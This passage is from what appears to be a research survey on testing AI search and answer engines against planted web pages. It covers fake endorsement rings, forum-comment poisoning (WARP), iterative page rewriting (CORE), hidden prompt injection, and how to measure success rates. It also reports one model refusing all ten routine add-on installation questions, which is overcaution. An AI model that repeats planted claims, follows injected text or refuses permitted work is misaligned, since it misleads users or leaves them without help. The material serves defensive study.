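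Fabricated endorsements worked best. Lasso surrounded its page with several fake editorial articles that repeated the claim, and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick promoted it in 92% of runs. When Lasso combined the endorsements with a ranked-list format, the rate rose to 98%. The same combination succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in 84% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted, while Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted.

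The published accounts disagree about how many techniques Lasso tried. Underhill gives 24. The CloudTweaks interviewer gave 17 single techniques plus five combinations, 22 in all, and Saban answered without correcting the figure. If each setup was run fifty times on each of five models, 22 setups would give 5,500 runs, very near the reported total, while 24 would give 6,000. The three published percentages also fit fifty runs per setup, since each corresponds to a whole number of runs out of fifty. This is a reconstruction, because neither account gives the number of runs per setup, but 17 single techniques looks like the right figure.

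The accounts also differ on the models. The interviewer said that four of the five were susceptible to at least one technique, but Underhill lists two, Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5, that resisted throughout. Both can be true if one of those two was occasionally fooled by a single technique. Only two models were fooled at very high rates, so "four of five" doesn't mean that most were easy to fool.

The meaning of the percentages depends mostly on whether a search engine had to find the recipe site. Saban says that Lasso kept the retrieval process and the outside content the same and changed only the model, and that the planted material competed with ten legitimate sources from a search engine. Live search would have been very hard to hold constant over thousands of runs, for the reasons Wen and colleagues found when they reworded questions slightly. Lasso most likely gave every model the same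 fixed set of pages, partly drawn from a real search, and Saban does not claim that any engine found the site unaided. The 92% and 98% are therefore the rates at which models accepted the false claim after receiving the planted pages. If a live search returned those pages in one run out of ten, even 98% acceptance would produce the false claim in fewer than one answer out of ten.

Endorsement also looks stronger in this setup than it probably would on the open web. One planted page among ten real ones is a small minority, but several planted pages that agree with each other make up a good part of what the model reads. On the open web, an attacker would have to get all of them past the ranking stage for the same question. That may be quite feasible on a thinly covered subject, as Luo and Chen's result for fake restaurants suggests, where all three top pages named the same invented restaurant.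 It would be far harder for celiac disease, because hospitals and patient groups publish a great deal about it.

Holding the pages constant allows a clean comparison between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-4-Maverick read the same false claim next to the same honest sources and produced opposite results, so retrieval cannot explain the difference. Saban draws the same conclusion, which is the best supported in the experiment. The rates for individual models will soon be out of date, as GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024.

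Saban also reports that some answers promoted the silver claim without citing Lasso's site. A tester who counts only citations would score those answers as harmless, although readers would find the claim even harder to trace to its source. This is a practical reason to use markers like those Liu and colleagues put into their articles.

### Tests on live engines

In an early test of production engines in 2024, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tried to sway the answers of Bing's chatbot and Perplexity. In their example, a hobby photographer asks which of two named cameras to buy. The engine looks up both names, so each seller's own page is almost certain to come up. Only some of their attacks were prompt injections. Zhang and colleagues point out that this work shows how a page can bias an answer, but not which sources the systems normally use or whether an attacker could write to them. Both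 products have changed a good deal since then, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

In the best-known live test, in February 2026, Thomas Germain of the BBC published a joke article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It put Germain first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. The engines had to find the page themselves, which makes the test more realistic than Lasso's, but it was a single case with no count of how often the answer appeared.

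Germain had almost no competition for the topic. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that the search trend for the subject was flat, which made it easy to dominate. This probably explains why Germain's personal site succeeded where the forty posts on Liu and colleagues' self-hosted blog failed. Those posts had to compete with other pages about real places, whereas nobody else ranks journalists by hot-dog eating. An established reporter's site may also have better standing with search engines than a new blog, but neither test separates the two explanations.

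Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title by publishing an article about a later contest in Paris that placed her first, but the AI answer still named Germain. Germain attributes this to the several pages that by then covered the first hoax, including the BBC's own report, which repeated the ranking in order to say that it was false. These pages may thus have served as endorsements without anyone intending it. A tester who publicizes a live test therefore changes the conditions for anyone who repeats it, which rarely happens with a bug in an order form.

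Liu and colleagues ran the only one of these live tests with systematic counts. Their first round covered an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a technology question that people already debated. All four of the engines aimed at English-speaking users cited the concept within seven days, but they differed greatly in what they did with it:

| Engine | Answers after the first citation | Linked to a planted article | Contained a marker |
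|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Google AI | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 | 2 |

The table starts from the day each engine first cited an article, so it leaves out the days when the attack had no effect. The margins of error are wide because there are so few answers. Even so, Perplexity linked to the planted articles in more than a third of its answers but never repeated a marker, which suggests that the articles had very little influence on the text of the answers.

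The other two subjects did much worse. None of the four engines in the table cited the invented product in the first week. Doubao, Wenxin and Qwen did, but only 5% of their answers after the first citation contained its markers. Of the four, only Perplexity cited the opinion article, and it never repeated the marker. The product is the closest match to the Norvik 40, so this first round suggests that one post on each of a few well-chosen sites would probably not have been enough for the heater company, at least with the English-language engines.

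In a larger repeat, Liu and colleagues invented ten more subjects, including products, foods and places, posted one article about each on three often-cited sites, and collected 2,100 answers. Answers about nine of the ten subjects included at least one citation or marker. Across all the answers, including those from engines that never picked up any planted content, 32% linked to a planted article and 29% contained a marker. The failure of the first invented product was therefore not typical of invented subjects. But these ten subjects, like the earlier inventions, had no competing pages. In the first round, only the opinion article was on a subject that honest writers already cover, and its result was the weakest of the three.

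### The WARP attack

An attacker can add a few words to a page that research agents already read instead of creating a new one. Zhang and colleagues call this method Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). The attacker first maps the sources for a topic, as GEO firms do, and picks out forum threads or other publicly editable pages that keep coming up. They then write a short passage recommending a product or company in the style of one of those pages and post it there as an ordinary comment.

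The method works because agents that run dozens of searches still tend to reach the same pages. Across 176 questions in 11 topic groups, sites with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved, and one agent returned to the same YouTube video for 11 differently worded product questions. So the attacker does not need to guess the user's wording. Zhang and colleagues chose topics where people look for community advice, so the overlap would be smaller on subjects that official sources dominate.

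The WARP tests intercepted the agents' search results and added about 13 words to the snippet for one page. The attack was simulated, since nothing false was published on the web, but the agents ran real searches and saw the added words only when a search returned the chosen page. That page came up in 57–76% of runs, depending on the agent. In those runs, the final report mentioned the invented name 38–51% of the time, which is 22–37% of all reports.

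Even when a search returned the planted text, the subject strongly affected whether the invented name appeared in the report. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45–100% of these reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a new roadside service blends into a discussion of alternatives to a well-known one, whereas an unknown coin prompts more caution. They also placed a passage of about 130 words at the end of a whole Reddit thread. The passage made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 30–53% of the reports from runs that retrieved it.

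After moderators of medical supplement forums acknowledged that people were already trying this, the team planted a recommendation for a nonexistent compound and ran 460 more questions adapted from such forums. The recommendation appeared in 10% of the reports. The agent received the planted text in only about a fifth of the runs, and it recommended the compound in nearly half of those.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial products. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described research agents as the tools that Google's AI search and ChatGPT use to fetch web content, but the attack ran only on the three open-source agents, with GPT-4o-mini writing the reports. For commercial agents, Zhang and colleagues only counted citations. User-written sites supplied 12% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only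 3 of 748 in those from OpenAI's Deep Research. That suggests OpenAI's product would be much harder to influence through a forum comment, though a page can influence a report that does not cite it. Posting a real comment could have settled the question, but Zhang and colleagues declined to do so.

### Who can give permission

In an ordinary penetration test, the client owns the system under attack. If OpenAI hired a tester, it could authorize any question put to ChatGPT, but not a misleading comment on Reddit or a false entry in an outside search provider's index. People who come across the planted page during the test have not consented to it either.

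Zhang and colleagues consider it unethical to put poisoned text on the live web because it would pollute shared information. Liu and colleagues did publish invented material, using ordinary accounts and trying to follow each site's rules, but they claim no formal review of their compliance and no endorsement from the sites. Germain published on a personal site, which required no one's consent, and asked the real journalists on the list for permission.

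The disagreement comes partly from what each test would have put online. A live version of WARP would place a false recommendation in a thread where people look for advice on supplements or antivirus software. A page about an invented concept could mislead only a few people, because hardly anyone would search for it. On that view, invented subjects are defensible, but a live copy of Lasso's silver claim would not be.

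Even harmless planted claims can reach people outside a test. Germain also wrote about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, and made up officers for the article. When the host of the Scientific American podcast searched for the subject during the interview, Google's overview presented an invented sergeant from Portland as real. That claim is unlikely to harm anyone. Testers also cannot count on ending a test by taking the page down, because citations to Liu and colleagues' pages continued after the pages were deleted.

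A tester who hires someone else to do the posting has even less control. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO firm $14 to promote PedoSAT, an imaging method they had made up, while posing as researchers who wanted publicity for a recent paper. Within 28 minutes the firm had put 13 posts on five Chinese sites, from accounts that had previously written about unrelated businesses. Doubao cited one of the posts within the hour and repeated its markers. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often it does. It showed more about how real campaigns operate than any of the self-published tests did, but it had the weakest clean-up, because the accounts belonged to the firm and the researchers could only ask for the posts to be taken down.

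Bug-hunting rules are poorly suited to this kind of work. Google's general rules have asked testers not to use black-hat SEO, which means raising a page's ranking with tricks that break a search engine's rules. A single honest-looking post about an invented product arguably doesn't count as black-hat SEO, but a ring of fake sites that endorse each other does, and it probably breaks Google's spam policy too. Testers who follow the rules therefore can't try Lasso's most effective technique on Google's live index, though dishonest companies can ignore those rules.

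A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programs for other companies, published one for AI testing. If an answer engine's owner adopted it, a tester would have some protection when questioning the engine in ways that its usual terms of use might forbid. A forum where the tester had planted a false claim could still delete the post and close the tester's account, and the safe harbour would not help a reader who acted on the claim.

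The company that runs an answer engine can avoid most of these difficulties because it controls how pages reach the model. It can insert the heater comparison into its own search results for a test account, without publishing it, and see what the model writes. This doesn't test whether the page would have ranked on its own. But when a live test could hurt someone, as with a claim about a nursery heater or a disease, it is the only responsible way to test whether the model will repeat the claim.

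## Red teaming in simulated search

Outside researchers can also insert a false page without publishing it if they build their own answer engine. They connect a model to a search tool they control, then add or alter a page before the model reads the results. Some store the results of one search and give every model the same pages.

In simulated search, nobody on the web sees the false page, so a tester can use a dangerous claim, such as the one about the Norvik 40's tip-over switch, instead of a harmless substitute. Luo and Chen altered stored search results because a fake brand on the live web would mislead real shoppers, and they considered the harm irreversible once search engines had indexed the brand. The method also takes less time and setup, since it needs no forum accounts or days of waiting for a crawler. Other researchers can repeat the test, and keeping the pages fixed allows a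 clean comparison between models, as in the Lasso experiment.

The drawback is that the tester ensures the page reaches the model, so most of these tests measure an acceptance rate, even when their authors call it an attack success rate.

### SafeSearch, step by step

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the most fully documented procedure in *SAFESEARCH*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They first checked whether ordinary searches return unreliable pages. Of 8,933 top-ranked results for questions like those real users ask, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar low-credibility sites. They also put 1,000 health questions to a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with and without search. Its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, and others may be corrections,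 so the figure is only a rough sign that poor pages affect advice.

To test this under controlled conditions, Dong and colleagues had a language model, o4-mini, write the test cases. The model first described a realistic situation in which a harm could occur. For the Norvik 40, this might be a parent asking which newly released heater is safest for a nursery. Next, o4-mini chose the harm, such as recommending a heater with no tip-over switch, and the kind of website that could cause it. The events had to postdate the tested models' training, because one outdated page among several current ones would be an unrealistic test. Finally, o4-mini wrote guidelines for the bad page and a checklist for judging the answer.

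Dong and colleagues then kept only the cases that passed two filters, which they ran on an agent built on Qwen3-8B. First, the agent had to produce the harm when the bad page was in its search results. Otherwise, a later model's good score might only mean that the case could never have worked. Second, the agent had to avoid the harm when the page was absent, so that the harm could be attributed to the page.

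The first filter also raises the scores, since it discards every page that failed to mislead Qwen3-8B. When Dong and colleagues kept only cases that defeated a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, success rates against other models were even higher. The absolute percentages depend considerably on how the researchers chose the cases, so comparisons between models on the same cases are more reliable.

The search tool returned the top five Google results with their text, and Dong and colleagues added one bad page at the end of the list. If the agent searched again, it got only genuine pages, so it could check the bad page's claim. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the bad pages and judged the answers against the checklist, and human reviewers agreed with its judgments more than 95% of the time.

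The final set had 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, misinformation and indirect prompt injection. Dong and colleagues ran them on 17 models in three agent designs. In the simplest, the search workflow, the system searches for the user's exact words and passes the results to the model. With tool calling, the model chooses what to search for and can search up to three times. The deep-research design splits the question into parts and searches in several rounds. Most runs date from September 2025, and those on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models from November 2025.

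The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the search workflow. The same model did better in the other designs, but the improvement was very uneven:

| GPT-4.1-mini, September 2025 | All cases | Misinformation | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search workflow | 90.5% | 96.7% | 88.9% |
| Tool calling | 77.8% | 90.6% | 79.4% |
| Deep research | 57.4% | 77.2% | 9.4% |

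Deep research almost eliminated prompt injection, but more than three quarters of the misinformation cases still worked. The misinformation column is the relevant one for the heater comparison. A hidden command probably looks out of place once the model has read several other pages, while a false cut-out time looks like any other specification.

Much of the benefit came from searching more. When GPT-4.1-mini with tool calling could choose how many searches to run, it gave the harmful answer about 74% of the time, whether its limit was three or nine. When Dong and colleagues forced it to use all its searches, the rate fell to 50% with three and 37% with nine. But only the first search returned the bad page, so each further search diluted it. A real attacker's page may well come up again, since the research agents in Zhang and colleagues' WARP tests kept returning to the same sources. *Security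 of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test called Breadcrumbing in which a single false page often got lost among the others, but attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker could add one coordinated entry to the results of every search.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally did better than the rest. The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling, at 4.6% in November 2025. Adding a reminder to the prompt that some websites may be unreliable helped very little, although GPT-4.1-mini could pick out 44% of the bad pages when detecting them was its only task. Users would have had little warning, because the answers seemed about as helpful with the bad page as without it. With tool calling, a model rating them for helpfulness gave average scores of 92.2 out of 100 with the page and 91.4 without it.

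### What makes a planted page persuasive

Dong and colleagues gave every agent the same page and did not ask for it to be persuasive. Chen, Ren and colleagues varied the page in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (June 2026). They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, stored real Google results for them, and replaced either the first result or the first three with false ones. Thirteen models then searched these results as agents.

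Averaged over the models, instructions hidden in a page's code got the attacker's product recommended in 0.3% of runs. One page that posed as an institution succeeded in 14.2% of runs. Three pages that seemed to come from different kinds of site and agreed with each other succeeded in 24.8%, and three that cited one another, starting from a fake authority, in 37.2%. On Gemini 3 Flash, the most susceptible model, success rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two seemingly separate sources and 77% with three, while showing the same source three times added nothing. The models seem to be swayed by the number of independent sources but can't tell whether the sources really are independent, which helps explain why the fake endorsements worked so well for Lasso.

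Luo and Chen, by contrast, used pages with almost nothing suspicious in them. Their fake-brand test covered 225 real products in 15 categories. They stored ten search results for each product in April 2026 and replaced only the main brand's name with a fake one in the first three. They counted a success when the fake name appeared in the final answer. It never appeared in 275 control runs with unaltered pages. With three altered pages, it appeared in 13.3% of answers from the most resistant model and 73.8% of answers from the least resistant.

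The models often added supporting claims of their own. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended a fake brand and praised it in ways that none of the pages did, including saying that it was "drop-tested across multiple impacts". A reader could mistake this praise for evidence from another source.

A fake brand is a poor purchase by definition, but in most real cases the product exists and the question is whether it suits the buyer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, which is separate from the *Position* paper by Wen, Zhang and colleagues, measured this directly. They wrote 600 shopping questions about six kinds of product, including baby monitors and air purifiers, and used ChatGPT's shopping research to collect candidate products and sources. A model, GPT-5.5, then split each question into hard requirements and softer preferences, and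 the researchers scored each product $i$ for question $q$:

$$U_q(i)=\alpha\,\kappa_q(i)+(1-\alpha)\sum_j w_j\,g_j(i)-\lambda R_q(i)$$

Here $\kappa_q(i)$ is the share of hard requirements that the product meets, $g_j(i)$ is how well it satisfies preference $j$, which has weight $w_j$, and $R_q(i)$ adds up penalties for problems such as missing evidence or safety concerns. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between these terms. In the correct ranking, products that meet every hard requirement come first, and $U$ decides the order after that. An attack does harm if it moves up a product that fails a requirement or scores below the best one. For example, a parent who asks for a heater that switches off when it tips over has stated a hard requirement, and the Norvik 40 fails it.

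For each question, Wen and colleagues picked three inferior products and rewrote one page from the seller of one of them, leaving every other source truthful. They tried 22 variants, some using a single trick, such as omitting a drawback or presenting a seller's page as an independent guide, and eight combining tricks into realistic documents such as buyer guides. As a control, they rewrote the page truthfully in the same format, to separate the effect of the deception from that of tidier writing.

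In the June 2026 results, the inferior product reached the top three in 3.4% to 12.7% of control runs on three mid-sized open models, and in 78% to 91% of runs with the realistic attacks. The largest increase was 83.2 percentage points, on Devstral Small 2. On the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate rose from 4.6% to 72.6%. One of the strongest documents was a selective comparison, the kind of document the heater company posted on its forum. With it, Qwen3.6-27B's first choice broke a hard requirement in 88% of cases, compared with 24% in the control.

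In SafeGEO's mechanism analysis, which used Gemma 4 31B, the product entered the top three 93% of the time when the answer overlooked its flaw and 59% of the time when the answer mentioned it. So a model may mention a drawback without giving it much weight. All four models were open. GPT-5.5 produced the requirements behind the correct ranking, and humans audited 60 cases.

These attacks require only writing, and Nimase and colleagues asked whether technical access would make them stronger. Their fifteen methods fall into three groups. Gradient-based methods use the weights of the ranking model, the numbers that define its behavior, to search for a string of words that raises the target. Black-box methods need only the model's answers or nothing at all. The remaining ten have a language model rewrite the description in a fixed style, such as a more authoritative one. They measured the gain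 as

$$\mathrm{NRG}=\frac{r_b-r_a}{L-1}$$

where $r_b$ and $r_a$ are the item's rank before and after the edit and $L$ is the length of the list, so a move from last to first scores 1.

In the October 2026 version of the paper, the gradient-based methods were the weakest, scoring 0.013 to 0.031. The six best rewriting styles scored 0.079 to 0.125, a gain of roughly one place. The strongest method, at 0.179 or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, was a black-box search that tried many versions and kept those the ranking model placed higher. It moved 24% of targets to first place. The order of the methods was similar on all four language models tested. The comparison favors the black-box search, which could query the exact prompt used in the test, while the gradient-based methods had to use a different one. The models also all date from 2024. Still, a heater company would learn from these results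 that testing drafts on the engine helps more than expert knowledge of how it works internally.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, developed CORE, a more effective version of this trial and error. CORE adds a review or an argument to a product's description, checks where the model ranks the product, and revises the text until the rank is good enough. In copied Amazon search results, it moved the last of ten products to first place 80.3% of the time, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The paper first appeared in February 2026 and tested models from 2024 and 2025.

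### Newer models and conflicting scores

One would like to know from these tests which models are safe. The two from June 2026 that included commercial models disagree badly. The table gives the share of runs in which four models recommended the planted product after the first three results had turned false:

| Model | Chen and colleagues, three agreeing pages | Luo and Chen, brand name swapped |
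|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.3% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.7% | 13.3% |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often told users that the false pages looked coordinated, and answered from the clean ones. Luo and Chen's pages were genuine reviews with one name changed, so there was less to notice. The models they tested also could not search again, and the questions were about shopping in China, where Claude may be less cautious than it is about health or law. Gemini 3 Flash's good result in Luo and Chen's test is harder to explain. A vendor could call the same model excellent or poor depending on which of these columns it quoted.

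Claude's resistance also made it less helpful. Chen and colleagues asked it ten questions about installing add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, with no false pages present. It gave no useful answer to any of them, and in eight cases it rejected the software or its add-ons altogether. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten properly, but when three false pages recommended an invented add-on, it always told the user to install it.

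The tests also conflict on whether reasoning helps. In a paired test, Luo and Chen found that switching reasoning on made two small open models worse, by 18 and 9 percentage points. Bi, Wang and colleagues found in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (September 2026) that switching it on cut the rate at which Kimi-K3 recommended a fake brand by 9.7 points, and Qwen3.8-27B's rate by 16. Their agents could keep searching and opening pages, whereas Luo and Chen's models had only ten stored pages, three of them false. Reasoning probably helps more when a model can look for other evidence. Even among Luo and Chen's models, those that named the fake brand and then rejected it had reasoned about six times as long as those that recommended it.

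Prompts urging caution were just as unreliable. When Luo and Chen told their models to be careful with unfamiliar brands, the share of answers containing fake brands rose by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 44 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A similar prompt in Bi and colleagues' test helped Claude Opus 4.8 at every level of attack but barely helped GPT-5.6-sol.

Bi and colleagues provide the most recent scores for commercial models that decide what to search for and read. Their simulated web held 72,039 genuine pages and 770 false ones, and the agents could search it for up to ten rounds. They presented the same false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion in a post, inside a guide or review, and on an official-looking page with ratings and certificates. They counted only runs in which the fake brand had reached the model. In that order, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the brand in 29.7%,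 38.6% and 51.6% of those runs, and GPT-5.6-sol in 33.3%, 47.6% and 46.8%. With the ordinary prompt, agents searched for and opened independent evidence about the brand in only about 2% of runs. Newer models therefore still have the problem, at least when recommending products.

### What the simulations leave out

Nearly all of these tests assume that the attacker has already done the hardest part, getting a page into the search results. Chen and colleagues state this assumption and warn against reading their rates as predictions for the live web. Bi and colleagues' agents did have to find the false pages, but they searched a closed collection with its own search function and without the spam filters or competing pages of a real index.

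Simulations also leave out the products most people use. Dong and colleagues could not test commercial search agents because their method needs access to the search tool, though they note that the companies' own testers could apply it. A model accessed through a developer interface may differ from the same company's app in its instructions, search provider and the number of pages it reads.

The best evidence on that gap is from *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (November 2026), in which Kong, Wang and colleagues put the same texts through both kinds of test. They invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each on a startup's public site. The six pages had identical specifications, but one had a plain description and five had descriptions and reviews rewritten by different GEO methods, including CORE. They gave the pages' addresses to ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking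 and Grok in Expert mode and asked for a ranking. They also gave the text directly to five models without web access.

Among the live products, CORE's page came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with about 17% expected by chance. When the page was supplied as plain text, it came first 82.5% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 57.5% with GPT-4o, but only 2.6% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, where the plain page won most often. Simulating the attack on DeepSeek would therefore have predicted the live results fairly well, but simulating it on Claude would have led a tester to conclude that CORE backfires. Any two of the live products chose the same winner for only 49% to 66% of brands.

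CORE had two advantages in this test. Some of its inventors ran it, and they had let CORE revise its losing pages using ChatGPT's rankings of them. The Gemini figures are unstable. With equal prices and the links in random order, CORE's page won 82.5% of the time, but in two fixed orders it won 23.8% and 28.8%. The page's position can't explain the drop, because it came last in one fixed order and first in the other. Kong and colleagues don't explain the drop either, which is a reason to be cautious about any single Gemini figure.

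Even this live test skipped the search, because the engines were given the addresses. In one variant, slightly closer to retrieval, the engine received only the brand's main page and had to find and open the product pages itself. CORE's success rate fell from 76.3% to 46.3% on ChatGPT but hardly changed on Grok. Since one extra step reduced a planted page's success that much on ChatGPT, a real search against established competitors would probably reduce it more.

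The missing retrieval stage makes attack success rates in simulation too high, but fixed attacks can make them too low. Most of these tests use pages written in advance, whereas a GEO firm can watch which posts work and rewrite the rest. Dong and colleagues report that their detector caught bad pages mostly because little had been done to disguise them. Nimase and colleagues had a language model judge whether a description was written to influence the ranking, but none of their attackers optimized its text to get past that judge. A defence's good score against such pages is therefore weak evidence that it would stop a company that keeps trying. This matters most in tests of defences, such as *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), which found existing safeguards largely ineffective.

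*ANGLER* (2026), published in October, did use an adaptive attacker, but against agents that operate websites, and with prompt injection instead of false evidence. It tested newer models than most of the GEO studies did. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with malicious content on a page in at most 5.4% of runs for any type of attack, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. A more direct form of prompt injection still succeeded about a third of the time against both. A model's resistance to one kind of planted content is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another, and a model that ignores hidden commands may still rely on the heater comparison.

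## Measuring how often and how badly a manipulation works

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which runs it counts. Lasso's 98% counts only runs in which the model had received the planted pages. The 10% that Zhang and colleagues reported for their invented supplement counts every question they asked, so the two figures can't be compared.

### Retrieval times acceptance

The success rate over all runs is the retrieval rate, $r$, times the acceptance rate, $a$:

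$$\text{end-to-end success rate}=r\times a$$

Studies that supply the page, as Dong and colleagues did in SafeSearch, fix $r$ at 1 and report $a$ alone.

Measuring retrieval and acceptance separately can change which system looks weaker. Two of the research agents in the WARP tests, Co-STORM and STORM, named the invented product about equally often in runs where they retrieved the planted snippet (50.6% and 48.6%). But STORM retrieves about 28 different pages per question and Co-STORM about 12, so STORM retrieved the snippet in more runs (76.2% against 60.6%). This made STORM the easier target overall, and its reports named the product in 37.1% of all runs, against 30.7% for Co-STORM.

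Both rates also depend on the wording of the same page, so a tester can't take $r$ from one version and $a$ from another. *Can It Reach the Generator?* gives an example from product search, where a small open model did both the reranking and the recommending. A fixed command telling the model to prefer a product got that product into the top three recommendations in 41–46% of cases when the researchers supplied the page. When the page had to get through search and reranking first, the rate fell to 12–18%, partly because the command diluted the words that matched the shopper's query. One version of CORE, the trial-and-error method, gained about four percentage points from the same change because its text repeated the query several times, which helped it in search.

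When an attack takes several steps, its overall success rate is the product of the success rates of each step. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which covers false entries in an assistant's stored memory, multiplies three rates: how often the attack writes the entry, how often the assistant later retrieves it, and how often the assistant then uses it. If each step works 80% of the time, the whole attack works only 51% of the time.

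### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The company that runs an answer engine adds the Norvik 40 comparison to a private copy of its index and asks 100 questions that parents might ask about nursery heaters. The search returns the page for 10 of them. The tester runs each of those 10 questions five times with the page in the results, and the model repeats the false claim about the tip-over switch in 46 of the 50 runs.

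Acceptance is 92%, and end-to-end success is 0.10 × 0.92, or about 9%. Both figures are correct, but only the first would meet OpenAI's rule that a reported behavior should reproduce at least half the time.

Neither figure is exact, because another 50 runs would give a slightly different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

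where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of runs and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 46 successes in 50 runs it gives 81% to 97%. The simpler textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, fails near the extremes. For 49 successes in 50 runs it extends past 100%, and for none it has no width at all. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for anything below a few hundred data points.

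The retrieval rate, 10 out of 100, has an interval of 6% to 17%, which is much wider in proportion. It accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the end-to-end figure, which could plausibly be from 5% to 16%. Asking more questions would narrow that range, but running the model another thousand times on the same ten questions would barely change it.

Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. If Lasso's 92% and 98% each come from fifty runs, as the published figures suggest, they differ by three runs. The confidence interval for the higher figure extends down to about 90%, so adding the ranked-list format to the fake endorsements may not have made them more effective.

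It is also easy to read too much into a result of zero successes. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 50 independent runs is $(1-p)^{50}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 5.8%. Fifty runs without a success are therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, or 7% by the two-sided Wilson interval. Lowering the first bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a success.

All of this treats the runs as independent, but runs of the same question are not. The model may repeat the cut-out time nearly every time someone asks which heater is safest, and almost never when someone asks for independent test results. Fifty runs of the first question give a good estimate for that question but almost no information about the second. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats related questions as clusters. If the results within a cluster always agree, the cluster counts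 as one observation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the same idea to repeated answers to one question.

A common approximation for the number of independent runs that a sample is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

with $m$ runs per question and $\rho$ measuring how alike the runs of one question are, from 0 to 1. If $\rho$ is 0.5 in the heater test, its 50 runs are worth about 17, and the interval for acceptance widens to roughly 70–98%. If all 50 runs had used a single question and $\rho$ were 1, they would be worth one. Nimase and colleagues met the same problem with their 729 target items, which belonged to only 83 lists, and they computed their intervals by resampling whole lists.

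The tester also has to decide which questions the rate should describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of figure. As ExecutiveGov summarizes them, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. A company that wants to know what parents will see needs the second kind of figure, which is less certain, and test questions that resemble what parents type.

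### What counts as a success

A person or program must decide whether each answer repeated the claim. Searching the text for the product's name is easy but crude. An answer that says "some posts claim the Norvik 40 cuts out in under a second, but no independent test confirms it" contains both the name and the claim, but it still protects the reader.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) shows that the scoring method can change whether a defence appears to work. Dahal and Xiong added one false passage per question to a document collection, asked a small Llama model 100 questions, and scored the same saved answers in two ways. A text search found the false answer in 60 of the 100 responses, both with and without a defence that filters suspicious passages. When a language model judged whether each response endorsed the false answer, the count was 35 without the defence and 11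 with it. The judge's counts are more believable, because when Dahal and Xiong read the 20 responses in which the defence seemed to have introduced the false answer, they found that 14 mentioned it only to question or reject it. Zhang and colleagues' WARP rates count any report that contains the invented name, so they probably overstate how often the agents recommended it.

Counting citations is also unreliable. It misses manipulated answers that give no citation, like the silver claims in Lasso's test, and it can overstate an attack's effect. For example, Co-STORM cited the planted source every time the source appeared in its input, but named the product in only half of those reports.

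An AI judge makes mistakes as well, and they distort the rate in a predictable way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

$$\text{measured rate}=s\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

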